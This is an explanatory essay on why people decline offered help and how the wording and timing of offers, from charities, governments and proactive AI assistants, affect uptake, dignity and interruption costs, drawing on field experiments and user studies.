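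Many refusals have nothing to do with stigma or privacy. Of the 107 people who declined to use Tabatha, 40 said they didn't need mental health services, 36 had no interest in chatbots, 33 preferred to talk to a human about their mental health and 20 had no time (they could choose more than one reason). A person who is well, or who has a good therapist and prefers to talk to her, doesn't meet the definition of underuse.

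Doubts about accuracy can be reasonable too. In the sexual health interviews, one person wanted only an idea of their risk from a chatbot and didn't expect a diagnosis. Others thought its wording was slightly off, or wanted a doctor to put them at ease before they opened up. About 65 percent of survey respondents were already comfortable discussing sexual health with a professional, so embarrassment wasn't keeping most of them from a clinic.

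People's doubts about chatbots are well founded in a mental health crisis. In their systematic review *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots often assess risk poorly, don't follow clinical guidelines consistently and are slow to refer people to crisis services and human support. Choosing not to rely on a chatbot in a crisis may therefore be a good decision.

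### When an assistant suggests human help

An assistant that responds well will often suggest a doctor, a therapist or a crisis line. The person must then decide whether to accept this second offer of help, and her reasons for turning to a program still apply. The consultant talks to a chatbot about her panic attacks because the cost to her is almost zero. If the chatbot recommends a therapist, she again faces the cost of 17 that kept her from going before. The recommendation will change her mind only if the conversation has made therapy seem more useful or less frightening.

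Many people may be in this position. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicidal plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT (cited in Bentley, 2026). The figure does not measure whether they contact anyone afterwards.

People often ignore such referrals. Van der Burgt reports in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that around 3,800 people a month take the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's anonymous online self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70 percent score high for the severity of their thoughts, but fewer than 10 percent of all test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people were already on a suicide prevention website, and the helpline was only a click or two away.

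In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock describe a 2017 attempt to get more people to use crisis services. They ran it on Koko, an app where people post about their problems and other users reply. Software and human moderators picked out 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked about half of them, chosen at random, how likely they were to try one.

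Only 22 percent of that half answered "very likely." The others saw a menu of common concerns. They could tap on any that applied and read a short reply, which acknowledged the concern and corrected misconceptions. The most popular choices were these:

| Concern | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53% |
| "Don't want police called" | 43% |
| "Thoughts too intense" | 31% |
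| "Don't trust professionals" | 20% |
| "Don't have a phone" | 14% |

Someone who tapped on the concern about the police, for example, learned that fewer than 1 percent of calls to crisis lines lead to emergency visits. The most common answer was harder to deal with because it wasn't a misconception. The people who gave it had come to talk to somebody and were given a list of services instead. They may have felt dismissed, like the patients whose doctors told them to refer themselves.

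Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9 percent of the group that got the extra questions said yes, compared with 39.8 percent of those who saw only the list. That's a sizable difference for a few short messages, about one more person using a crisis service for every 11 who got the extra questions.

But only 41 percent of participants replied. If everyone who didn't reply had used nothing, the figures would be 20.5 and 16.1 percent, and it would take about 23 people to gain one more user. Reply rates were similar in both groups, so missing answers probably didn't create the whole effect, but people at high risk were slightly less likely to reply. The outcome was also self-reported, and people who had just discussed their reasons for avoiding a crisis line may have felt more pressure to say they had used one. Morris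 co-founded Koko.

We can't tell from the trial which part of the messages worked. Just asking people how likely they were to use a service might have made some of them more likely to use one. The researchers found no link between the concerns people read about and whether they later used a service, although the groups were too small to rule one out. Stated intentions weren't a very good guide to later use. Among those who later replied, 31 percent of the people who had said they were very likely to try a service hadn't done so, while 43 percent of the reluctant people had.

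Koko's bot offered buttons and fixed replies. A current assistant could ask someone why they don't want to call and respond to their worry. That might work better, or it might keep them chatting longer without leading to a call. If the cautious estimate of about 4 percentage points held for the people in OpenAI's count, about 50,000 more people a week would contact a service. But ChatGPT's users may respond quite differently, and only a trial with a current assistant could show whether they do.

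Surveys suggest that people would take a chatbot's advice more seriously than these results imply. In the sexual health survey, Nadarzynski and colleagues asked participants what they would do if a chatbot said they were at higher risk of an infection than others their age. Fifty-one percent said they would visit a clinic, 17 percent would call one, 14 percent would order a home test and only 4 percent would do nothing. But people don't always do what they say they would in a survey. Tabatha sent a follow-up message to 56 people two weeks after suggesting resources. Nine opened it, and five said they had used any of the resources.

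In the sexual health survey, 42 percent of respondents said they would do nothing when the chatbot estimated their risk as lower than average, ten times as many as when it estimated their risk as higher. Doing nothing is sensible if the estimate is right, but a private, reassuring answer that is wrong could keep someone away from a clinic they would otherwise have visited.

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who regarded contact with other people as essential in a crisis. The researchers conclude that an assistant should make a person more ready to take a positive step, such as contacting someone, while reducing any intention to do harm. By this standard, an assistant could help someone who isn't ready to phone a crisis line by working out with her what she would say to her sister, though a count of calls to the crisis line wouldn't include that help.

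## How the wording of an offer changes uptake and dignity

Koko's short replies both reassured people and corrected misconceptions about crisis lines, so the trial can't show what the reassurance did by itself. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers have to offer everyone the same help on the same terms and vary only the message about the person receiving it.

*Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?* (Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, 2024) found that people who struggled to afford food were less willing to accept money than food from a charity, apparently because the money felt more shameful. The study compared two kinds of help, so it doesn't show how the wording of an offer affects uptake.

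Most of the strong experiments on framing involve aid from charities or governments. Some have tens or hundreds of thousands of participants and record what people did, which is better evidence than how people say they would respond to an imagined pop-up. But help with rent isn't much like help with slides, so anything these experiments suggest about AI assistants is an inference.

### Three messages about the same cash

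Catherine Thomas, Nicholas Otis and three colleagues gave 565 residents of low-income settlements in Nairobi the same cash payment, worth about two days' wages, but randomly varied the name and stated goal of the organization behind it. FinDev Gateway's *Beyond "The Poor"* (2024) gives the wording. A "Poverty Alleviation Organization" wanted to "reduce financial hardship among the poor." An "Individual Empowerment Organization" wanted people to pursue personal goals and become financially independent. A "Community Empowerment Organization" wanted people to be able to "support those they care about" and help their communities grow.

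The poverty message was realistic. According to FinDev Gateway, 97 percent of the 30 largest cash transfer programs in Africa have mission statements that emphasize what recipients lack.

Participants then answered questions that reinforced the message and chose from six videos, two about business skills and four for entertainment. The researchers treated choosing a business video as a sign that people wanted to build their abilities. The table, based on the paper's abstract in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), shows the results relative to the poverty message.

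| Outcome | Individual message | Community message |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | Higher | Higher |
| Expected social mobility | Higher | Higher |
| Stigma | No significant change | Lower |
| Choice of business videos | No significant change | More frequent |

Thomas's explanation is cultural. People in these crowded settlements depend heavily on each other, so "you can do well only if the people around you also do well," she told Stanford News (*'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'*, 2020). Praise for financial independence may seem natural to a California charity but a little irrelevant to people in Nairobi.

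This is plausible, but the researchers tested the messages on recipients in only one city. To show that the best wording depends on culture, they would have to give the same messages to recipients somewhere else and find that a different one worked best. The individual message may also have affected stigma too slightly for the study to detect.

Everyone in the experiment received the cash, so the results don't show whether a bad message makes people refuse aid. FinDev Gateway describes an imaginary villager who resents being labeled "poor" but takes the food because she wants to feed her children. A charity that measured only uptake would count her as a success. People can therefore accept help even when the offer hurts their dignity, and they are most likely to do this when they badly need the help.

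The Nairobi team also tested an inexpensive way to choose a message, asking small groups of recipients to predict which one would most motivate their community to build skills. These forecasts ranked the messages more accurately than participants' own evaluations or small pilot experiments did. In a separate online survey of 1,400 potential American donors, the wording made no difference to how much they were willing to give, so charities may not need a demeaning message to raise money.

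### Rental assistance in Austin and Denver

*Improving delivery of the social safety net* (Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2023) tested whether a less stigmatizing message gets more people to apply for help. During the pandemic, American cities had unusually large amounts of money for tenants who were behind on rent, and many struggled to distribute it. The two field experiments included 117,073 email and postal addresses.

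*Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, 2023) describes two versions of an email that the city of Austin sent to about 54,500 residents. Half got plain information about the program. The other half got the same information, along with assurances that it wasn't their fault if they were struggling to pay rent and that many residents might need extra help because of the pandemic. The second version also described the money as assistance that eligible residents deserved, and put less emphasis on the selection process.

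In Denver, the researchers sent similar postcards to about 50,500 households that probably rented their homes, and sent nothing to another 12,000. Denver also recorded what happened after people expressed interest, which Austin's email system couldn't do.

| Step | No message | Information only | Destigmatizing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an application link (Austin) | not tested | 2.0% | 2.7% |
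| Requested an application (Denver) | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Submitted an application (Denver) | 0.53% | 0.66% | 0.73% |
| Received money (Denver) | 0.28% | 0.47% | 0.51% |

The figures for requests cover only about 25,200 households, because two of the three nonprofits that handled applications didn't keep systematic records of requests.

In Austin, the share of recipients who clicked any link in the email rose by 36 percent, from 2.2 to 3.0 percent, far more than chance would explain. But a click takes a second, and nobody knows how many of the extra visitors applied.

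In Denver, the information on the postcards raised uptake more than the destigmatizing wording did. Requests were 52 percent higher among households that got the plain postcard than among those that got none. The destigmatizing postcard drew about 18 percent more requests than the plain one, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the wording had no effect. The wording accounted for about a third of the total increase in requests and submitted applications, and less than a fifth of the increase in households that received money. None of these differences between the two postcards was statistically significant.

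The new wording may still have helped. About seven more households per 10,000 applied after the destigmatizing postcard than after the plain one, but Lasky-Fink calculates that the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20. The margin of error runs from seven fewer to 21 more. Since the new wording cost nothing extra, even a tiny benefit would justify it. Four more households per 10,000 received money, which would total about $11,000 at the average payment of $2,837.

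In Denver, the destigmatizing postcard increased applications by 11 percent compared with the plain postcard and by 38 percent compared with no postcard. Kassirer and colleagues cite research in which a simple change of message raised applications for government aid by about 40 percent. They probably mean the 38 percent increase, so readers can easily overestimate the effect of the wording.

Affordable Housing Online's *Taking the Stigma Out of Rental Assistance Increases Applications* highlights a larger share of Black applicants among households that got the destigmatizing postcard. According to the supplement by Lasky-Fink and Linos, Black applicants' share was 26 percent, compared with 17 percent for the plain postcard. But these percentages represent 14 and 11 people, and two thirds of all applications didn't include the applicant's race. The evidence from neighborhoods is slightly better.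 The destigmatizing postcard raised requests more in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, although submitted applications didn't follow the same pattern.

### Less shame, but few extra applications

To find out what the wording changed, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed each of 622 online participants with household incomes below $50,000 one of the two Denver postcards. Those who saw the destigmatizing version said they would feel less ashamed to apply, averaging about 0.4 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7 than the 4.2 average for the other version. They were also less likely to say that applying would lower their opinion of themselves.

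Participants' expectations of other people changed less. Their agreement that most people would look down on them fell by 0.17 points, which could be chance. They were also no more likely to say they would apply, with a difference of 0.08 points.

In the decision rule, the wording seems to reduce s, the harm to a person's view of herself, more than r, the expected harm to her reputation. A tenant may believe a city's postcard that says her debt isn't her fault, but she has no reason to think that her neighbors got the same postcard and changed their minds.

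A small reduction in s will also change few decisions. In the consultant's original example, the expected benefit was 16 and the drawbacks totaled 17, including 3 for s. If better wording cut s by a tenth, the total would fall to 16.7, and she would still decline. She would accept if it halved s, which would bring the total down to 15.5. So kinder wording can make many people feel a little better, but it can change the decisions only of those who were already close to accepting.

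Shame itself may still matter a great deal. In Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, four nationally representative surveys with 11,164 participants in total separate the stigma of receiving benefits into four parts:

- negative beliefs about people who receive them
- the shame people would feel themselves
- the judgment they expect from others
- the poor treatment they expect while applying

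Among low-income respondents, the shame they would feel was the best predictor of willingness to apply. An increase of one standard deviation in shame was associated with a drop of almost 19 percentage points in willingness, compared with 12 points for the same increase in negative beliefs about recipients in general.

These are associations between answers in a survey, so they don't show that reducing shame by the same amount would make 19 percent more people apply. Someone who dislikes a program for political reasons may report both more shame and less willingness to apply. But the survey helps explain why experiments on wording disagree. A reassuring message can't remove much shame if there was little to begin with, and some programs carry far more shame than others. The shame of receiving cash welfare, for example, was almost half a standard deviation higher than that of receiving Medicaid,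 the public health insurance program.

This may explain why an earlier message intended to reduce stigma didn't, according to Lasky-Fink, meaningfully increase uptake. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli had added it to letters about the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. They noted that people attach less stigma to this credit than to many other benefits. The credit's name may already reduce stigma, because "earned" implies that recipients have worked for it.

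The explanation doesn't fit every case, though. Lasky-Fink also tested messages about food assistance, a traditionally stigmatized benefit, on about 276,000 California college students who were probably eligible. Simpler wording increased applications by 7 percent compared with the usual message, but further changes meant to make applying feel less uncomfortable didn't increase them further. Sending a postcard as well as an email nearly doubled the application rate. Perhaps many students hadn't read the email, so more tactful wording couldn't have affected them.

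### Describing help as something people already own

An offer can also be worded so that accepting it doesn't seem like asking for help. De La Rosa, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological ownership interventions increase interest in claiming government benefits*, described benefits as money the recipient already owned. They ran three field experiments with 60,729 low-income Americans who were probably eligible for the tax credit or a pandemic stimulus check.

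In the first experiment, 29.9 percent of people who got the ownership message visited the website for claiming the tax credit, compared with 15.5 percent of those who got a plain message. The ownership message also raised the share who clicked "Get Started" from 5.1 to 11.5 percent. It had a smaller effect for the stimulus check, raising visits from 14.0 to 17.5 percent.

The third experiment compared four messages. The plain one told people they were eligible for a credit of a certain amount, and the ownership one told them the credit "belonged" to them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A third mentioned a deadline, and a fourth mentioned the millions of people like them who had already filed. The ownership message brought 36.7 percent of recipients to the website, compared with 27.5 percent for the deadline message, 20.7 percent for the plain message and 17.4 percent for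 the message about other filers.

That last result is a reason for caution about trying to make an offer less embarrassing by saying that everybody accepts it. De La Rosa and colleagues point out that it conflicts with most research on social norms, so it may be unusual. The Austin email also mentioned that many people needed help, yet it got more clicks. One difference is that it gave the pandemic as the cause. People may find it more comforting to learn that their difficulty has an outside cause than that many others have filed a form. These experiments didn't compare the two messages directly, though, and the Austin email changed several things at once.

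De La Rosa and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 810 people to find out why the ownership message worked. Participants who read that pandemic relief funds were theirs felt less uncomfortable about asking for help, and 68 percent wanted more information, compared with 54 percent of those who read a plain message. A separate test found no sign that ownership wording made benefits seem less stigmatized. The discomfort seems to come from asking, and people don't feel they are asking when they collect something of their own.

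However, all these experiments measured visits, clicks and interest. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025) checked whether people filed the tax return they needed to get their money. In four field experiments with 542,804 people in total, California sent messages about pandemic payments and an expanded tax credit for families with children. Two compared an ownership message with one that emphasized how simple the process had become.

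The ownership email led to 0.15 percentage points fewer returns than the simplicity email, a difference that could easily be chance. The ownership text message led to 0.05 points more returns through the program's website, or one more per 2,000 people. That increase was statistically significant, but the increase in state tax returns, which included those filed elsewhere, was not. By comparison, sending any email raised returns by 1.9 points.

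These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the ownership message now had to compete with another carefully designed message instead of a plain one, and filing a tax return takes much more effort than clicking. But they show that a large gain in interest can shrink before anyone gets any money. Similarly, when Linos and colleagues added a helpline number to a recorded phone message, more people called the helpline, but the number who filed a return didn't rise.

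### High standards and confidence

Unlike an offer of benefits, which depends on eligibility, an offer to help with someone's work can imply criticism of it, so research on teachers' comments is also relevant. In *wise feedback*, a teacher tells a student that she is criticizing his work because she has high standards and believes he can meet them. This gives the student a flattering reason for the criticism before he can think of an insulting one.

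In a 1999 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross, Black and white university students received criticism of an essay from a white reviewer. Black students given only criticism were more likely than white students to suspect bias, and were less motivated to revise. The difference largely disappeared when the reviewer also mentioned high standards and expressed confidence that the student could meet them.

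David Yeager and colleagues later tried this with American seventh graders. Teachers marked essays, and the researchers attached a note to each one. Some students read that the teacher had high expectations and knew they could reach them, and others read only that the comments were feedback on their paper. With the first note, the share of students who revised their essay rose from 17 to about 71 percent among Black students and from 62 to 87 percent among white students.

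Those effects are very large for a single sentence, and they come from only a few dozen students, so the true effects are probably much smaller. In the team's second experiment, everyone had to revise, and the high-expectations note improved the final drafts. This supports the idea, but a large replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

Wise feedback is also hard for software to copy. A teacher has read the student's earlier work, will read the next draft and may be disappointed by it. If ChatGPT tells the consultant it knows she can do better, she may reasonably wonder how it knows. The original studies also concerned students who had reason to suspect prejudice. The consultant may find a program tactless without suspecting it of bias, so there would be less mistrust for the note to remove.

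### Evidence on the wording of AI offers

The AI experiments don't quite test these ideas. Harari and Amir found no clear difference between offering help and providing it at once, but both versions implied that the person needed help. In Diebel and colleagues' experiment, CoCreator remarked on slow progress only in the unrequested version, so we can't tell how much of the loss of confidence came from the tactless remark and how much from the assistant speaking first.

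Almog's reassurance that workers had solid records didn't increase their use of the AI, and many felt they had to live up to the reassurance. Expressing confidence in someone's ability can therefore add pressure, which is a reason to be careful with software that copies wise feedback. But Almog's message described what an evaluator believed and wasn't part of an offer of help.

None of these experiments compares offers of the same AI help that describe it as normal, as building on the user's work, or as a check. The case for all three framings comes from research about people and governments.

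### One offer in five wordings

Suppose ChatGPT can suggest three outlines for the consultant's slides, based on the data she has already uploaded. It will produce the same outlines whichever of the invented messages below she sees, and she can decline any of them. As before, s and r stand for the harm to her self-view and her reputation.

| Framing and message | What it implies | Cost it affects | Evidence |
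|---|---|---|---|
| **Deficit:** "You seem to be stuck. Would you like three outlines?" | She can't manage alone | Raises s | Moderate for aid, suggestive for AI |
| **Normal:** "Renewal data is hard to summarize. Would you like three outlines?" | The task is hard for most people | Lowers s | Mixed for aid, untested in the AI studies above |
| **Ownership:** "Your plan includes three outlines for this project. Would you like to see them?" | She is using something she already has | Lowers s by making it feel less like asking | Strong for clicks on benefits, weak for completed claims |
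| **Building on her work:** "Your point about March could lead the deck. Would you like three outlines that use it?" | She has already contributed something valuable | Lowers s, perhaps also r | Indirect, from research on help and feedback |
| **Check:** "Would you like three outlines to compare with yours?" | She is the author and will judge the result | Lowers s, perhaps also r | Indirect |

The deficit message has the most evidence against it, because a similar framing did badly in Nairobi and CoCreator's remark made programmers less confident. It may still get the most clicks from someone who knows she is stuck, since it is the only message that mentions her problem. She could accept the outlines but resent the program, like the villager who takes the food.

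The normal message attributes the difficulty to the data and doesn't mention what other consultants do, so it follows the Austin email more closely than the tax message about millions of other people. It could backfire if she finds the data easy, because the program would be offering an excuse for a difficulty she doesn't have.

Telling someone that the help already belongs to her is backed by the largest experiments, but it may suit AI the least. A tax credit is hers by law, and she loses money if she doesn't claim it. An AI assistant's outlines don't exist until she asks for them, and her employer probably paid for the subscription. The message might help if she sees the assistant as part of her equipment, like a spreadsheet, but she may also read it as an advertisement.

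The offer that builds on her work treats her as capable, as Nadler's autonomy-oriented help does. It could also affect r, because she could truthfully tell her manager that the main point was hers. But the offer works only if the point about March is good. Otherwise it is flattery, which may make her more receptive but won't improve the slides.

The check leaves the decision to her, and it may also protect her reputation, since few managers think less of someone who compares alternatives. But it only makes sense once she has an outline. If her slide is still empty, an offer to compare outlines will remind her that she doesn't have one.

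Her manager sees only the finished slides and perhaps a note that she used AI, whichever message she was shown. Wording that makes her feel more competent can't change r much unless it also changes what colleagues believe. If r is the main reason she declines, the firm might gain more from having managers openly use the assistant than from rewriting the pop-up.

To choose between these messages, a company could start with the method from Nairobi and ask a small group of consultants which one their colleagues would accept. Consultants in Tehran, where Koutlaki found that offers can honor both parties, might well choose differently from those in Chicago. The company would still have to test these predictions against real offers and record whether people clicked, whether they used the outlines, and how they felt afterwards.

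## When an assistant should speak first

A tactful offer can still come at a bad moment. If ChatGPT offers the consultant three outlines while she is writing a sentence, she has to stop to read the message. A proactive assistant has to decide many times an hour whether to interrupt her, usually without knowing whether she needs help.

Microsoft's Office Assistant became the standard example of how not to offer help. Its English version, an animated paper clip that most people called Clippy, followed what users did in Word and offered help. Its best-known message began "It looks like you're writing a letter." Even when that was true, the user usually knew how to write one. The program had detected what the user was doing, but not whether they needed help. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Need Help?* that many early proactive assistants relied on preset messages or simple models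 and couldn't do what users expected of them.

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described a more careful method for deciding when to offer help in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. The program estimates how likely the person is to want help, then compares the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to current AI agents.

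### The threshold for an offer

Let p be the probability that the consultant needs help. If she does, an offer brings her a benefit B. If she doesn't, it costs her L, mostly the time and concentration she loses by reading and dismissing it. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected value of an offer is then

pB − (1 − p)L

which is greater than zero when

p > L / (L + B)

With B = 10 and L = 3 (invented numbers again), the assistant should offer help whenever the chance that she needs it is above 23 percent. The threshold is this low because the benefit of a useful offer is more than three times the loss from a useless one.

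So far, the rule includes only the cost of an unnecessary interruption. Harari and Amir's experiments suggest that unrequested help also makes people feel a little less competent, and that may happen even when they need it. We can add this as a psychological cost c, which the consultant pays for every unrequested offer. The expected value becomes pB − (1 − p)L − c, and the threshold becomes

p > (L + c) / (L + B)

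With c = 2, the threshold rises from 23 to 38 percent. If c were as large as B, the threshold would reach 100 percent, so the assistant should never speak first. If a more tactful message cut c to 1, the threshold would fall to 31 percent, so the assistant could offer help in more of the doubtful cases.

Horvitz's comparison also includes acting without asking. Suppose that finished outlines are worth 12 to the consultant if she needs them, because she doesn't have to answer a question first, but minus 10 if she doesn't, because she has to check and delete them. Acting is better than offering only when p is above 78 percent. If both options are equally threatening, as Harari and Amir roughly found, c doesn't change that figure. The assistant should stay silent when p is below 38 percent, offer between 38 and 78 percent, and act without asking above 78 percent.

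### The cost of staying silent

Under this rule, silence has a value of zero for everybody. But when the assistant stays silent, the consultant loses very little if she would have asked for help a minute later anyway, while someone who never asks loses the whole benefit.

To include this, let a be the chance that a person who needs help will ask for it. If asking costs nothing, the offer adds only (1 − a)B, and the threshold becomes

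p > (L + c) / (L + (1 − a)B)

The threshold is still 38 percent for someone who never asks for help, and it rises to 63 percent for someone who asks half the time. It reaches 100 percent for someone who asks four times out of five, so the assistant should not speak first with her. The median student in Tennessee wrote to Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the sessions with a mistake, which would put the threshold at about 44 percent.

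However, some people don't ask because asking makes them feel incompetent, and an unrequested offer may make them feel the same way. If c is 6 for someone who never asks, the threshold is 69 percent instead of 38 percent. Knowing only that someone never asks for help is therefore not enough to decide whether an assistant should offer it more or less often.

The rule also treats each offer as a one-time decision, although an assistant that stays silent now can still offer help later. If p is 50 percent and c = 2, an immediate offer is worth 1.5 on average. If waiting a minute would show for certain whether the consultant needs help, waiting is worth 4 on average, because the assistant could offer help only when she needs it. Waiting is better unless the delay removes more than half of the benefit.

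After ten useless messages from the assistant, the consultant may stop reading them and miss a helpful eleventh. The assistant also gets misleading feedback. Tang and colleagues point out that it can observe a refusal after a bad offer, but when it stays silent, it doesn't find out whether the person needed help. If its developers reward it for accepted offers, it will learn to choose moments when people readily accept, and may overlook others who would have benefited.

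### Proactive programming assistants

Programmers have tested these assistants more than most people have, partly because software can read their code and detect when it fails. Chen and colleagues built an assistant that made suggestions after a programmer was idle for five seconds, but left at least 20 seconds between suggestions. It also offered help immediately when the code produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the programmer could open or delete.

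In the study, 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with a proactive assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, in random order. Of the three proactive versions, the first only made suggestions, and the second could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code. The third was more persistent, waiting five seconds instead of 20 and showing five suggestions at a time instead of three.

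| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

Students did better work with the persistent version than with the ordinary assistant, but fewer than half preferred it, and many found it distracting or annoying. Students using the persistent version seemed to open more suggestions per task than those using the first version (9.5 against 6.4) but copy fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences could be due to chance.

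The gains over the ordinary assistant may not all come from speaking first, because the proactive versions could also read the student's code. The ordinary one had only what the student typed or pasted into the chat, and one student called it "pretty useless because it didn't have any of the context." Comparing the proactive versions with each other avoids this problem, but the persistent version lacked some of the instructions given to the other two, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent.

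In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 people each used three versions of a programming assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second could also start a conversation or edit the code without being asked, which reduced the time people needed to understand its responses but disrupted their work and left them less aware of what it was doing. The third could also attach conversations to particular lines of code, and it had a cursor that showed where it was working. People found this version less disruptive and more like working with a partner.

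People may mind an interruption less when they can see what the assistant is doing. But some participants felt they no longer understood their own code and worried about having to maintain it, and a visible cursor doesn't solve that problem.

### Five days of real work

These experiments were short and used set tasks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed professional developers through five days of their normal work. The assistant, built into a JetBrains code editor, offered to improve the quality of their code at three moments: when they gave the AI an unclear instruction, when they had just rejected one of its edits, and when they had committed their changes, meaning they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history.

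Developers opened 52 percent of the offers that followed a commit. Of the offers that came after they had rejected an edit, they opened 31 percent and actively dismissed 62 percent. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement." Another said that after a commit, developers are "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code."

Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial, and they are probably right that people welcome help more readily between tasks. But the offers differed in more than timing. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work has a new reason to doubt its next idea, and the offer after a commit was for something different, a review of finished changes. To isolate timing, the researchers would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

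The rates stayed fairly stable over the five days, while the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8. Developers may not have tired of the offers, or the people who found the assistant most annoying may have stopped using it first. One or two enthusiastic developers could also have raised the average, because the 229 offers went to so few people.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion in conversations the assistant started, compared with 101 seconds in those they started themselves, but this doesn't show that unrequested help is easier to understand. When the assistant started the conversation, it mostly offered patches that developers could apply with a click, whereas 42 percent of the suggestions they asked for were example snippets, which take longer to read and adapt.

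### Writing with partners that start the conversation

Programming has clear events, such as commits and failed tests. A pause in writing is harder to interpret, because the writer may be stuck or thinking well. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large software company wrote with AI "partners" for a week. They set up most of the partners themselves, choosing each one's job, which events could trigger it and under what circumstances it should help. For example, a partner might suggest evidence when the writer paused after an unsupported claim.

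A small tag then appeared beside the text. If the writer ignored it, it faded away within 15 seconds. If she clicked it, she saw a suggestion worded as a question, and she could ask the partner to write or revise the passage. She could then keep the change or reverse it.

The table combines the results with those from Kuo and colleagues' study. "Opened" means only that the person looked at the suggestion.

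| Moment of the offer | Activity | Offers | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer has selected some text | Writing | 145 | 65% |
| Developer has committed changes | Programming | 155 | 52% |
| Developer has given an unclear instruction | Programming | 35 | 46% |
| Writer has finished a sentence | Writing | 295 | 44% |
| Writer has paused | Writing | 660 | 36% |
| Developer has rejected an AI edit | Programming | 39 | 31% |

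Writers opened the most offers after selecting text, which is close to asking for help because it shows the assistant where to look. They opened far fewer after a pause in typing, the easiest signal to detect. An assistant that offers the consultant outlines whenever she stops typing would often interrupt her thinking. It would probably do better to wait until she finishes a slide or highlights a paragraph.

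The average session lasted 17 minutes and included about 17 offers, or about one a minute. Participants ignored 58 percent of them but rated the timing 7.9 out of 10. Chen and colleagues' persistent assistant was much less popular. Part of the difference may be that writers could ignore the tag by continuing to type, which lowers L in the rule. If L is 1 instead of 3, the threshold falls from 38 to 27 percent.

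But Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, and people may be more forgiving of an assistant they have set up themselves. All participants already used AI for writing at least weekly, and they avoided confidential work during the study. They might have minded a tag more if it had appeared while they were drafting a difficult email to their boss.

### Did people feel less in control?

Suggestions phrased as questions mostly worked well for the writers. One said that because they were questions, "I have still everything under control and I can decide." Another liked that the partner wasn't telling her what to do. The questions worked less well when a writer didn't know enough to answer them, and some then had to ask for examples.

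Programmers were more divided. In Kuo and colleagues' study, one developer wanted to call up the assistant with a keyboard shortcut, while another wanted the chat to open without asking first. A student in Chen and colleagues' study worried that relying on constant suggestions would leave people with a poor understanding of their code. If so, programmers could feel in control of each interaction while gradually losing control of their work.

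None of these studies measured self-threat the way Harari and Amir did, so they can't supply a value for c. Their participants had volunteered to try an AI assistant, and many already used one regularly. People who feel insulted by unrequested help may have been less likely to sign up.

### Which timing figures to trust

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier research, timing explained 40 percent of the variation in whether people accepted help from ComPeer, a chatbot that offers emotional support, and that people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at good moments. It describes a study of 18 users over two weeks. But *ComPeer* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 participants, who took part in a one-week comparison and then all used the chatbot in a second one-week study.

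The same passage describes Chen and colleagues' 65 students as 24 developers, and Pu and colleagues' experiment with 18 people as 24 interviews. This summary misstates the number of participants in all three studies, so designers shouldn't rely on its 40 percent and threefold figures.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues' own experiment is more useful. Thirty-two people answered general knowledge questions while a program used their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin to estimate when they were struggling. When the estimate passed a threshold, the program asked whether they wanted help. One version adjusted the threshold sensibly after each question, for example by offering help sooner if it had just missed a difficulty. Another made the opposite adjustments, and a third made random ones.

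People accepted 68 percent of the offers from the sensible version, 44 percent from the random one and 39 percent from the mistimed one. They answered 62, 55 and 51 percent of the questions correctly, respectively. The help was the same in all three versions, which is good evidence that timing matters, at least in a quiz where accepting help has almost no downside. The sensible version still offered help often, on about 14 of 20 questions. Some participants began to wait for help and felt frustrated when it didn't come. The simple threshold doesn't account for this effect of repeated contact.

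### Buttons, pauses, settings and undo

The least intrusive option is a visible button that does nothing until someone clicks it. This keeps L and c close to zero, but people who never ask for help may never click. Opening Khanmigo's chat automatically didn't lead students to use it more, so making help visible may not be enough. A fading tag also shows that the assistant has a specific suggestion, without making the person read it.

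An offer at a natural pause interrupts less, but it may come too late. If the consultant has misread the renewal data, she would probably rather find out before she builds ten slides on it. Some students in Chen and colleagues' study liked the proactive assistant because it caught mistakes early. An assistant could therefore save ideas for improvement until she finishes a section, but interrupt sooner for an error that would spoil later work.

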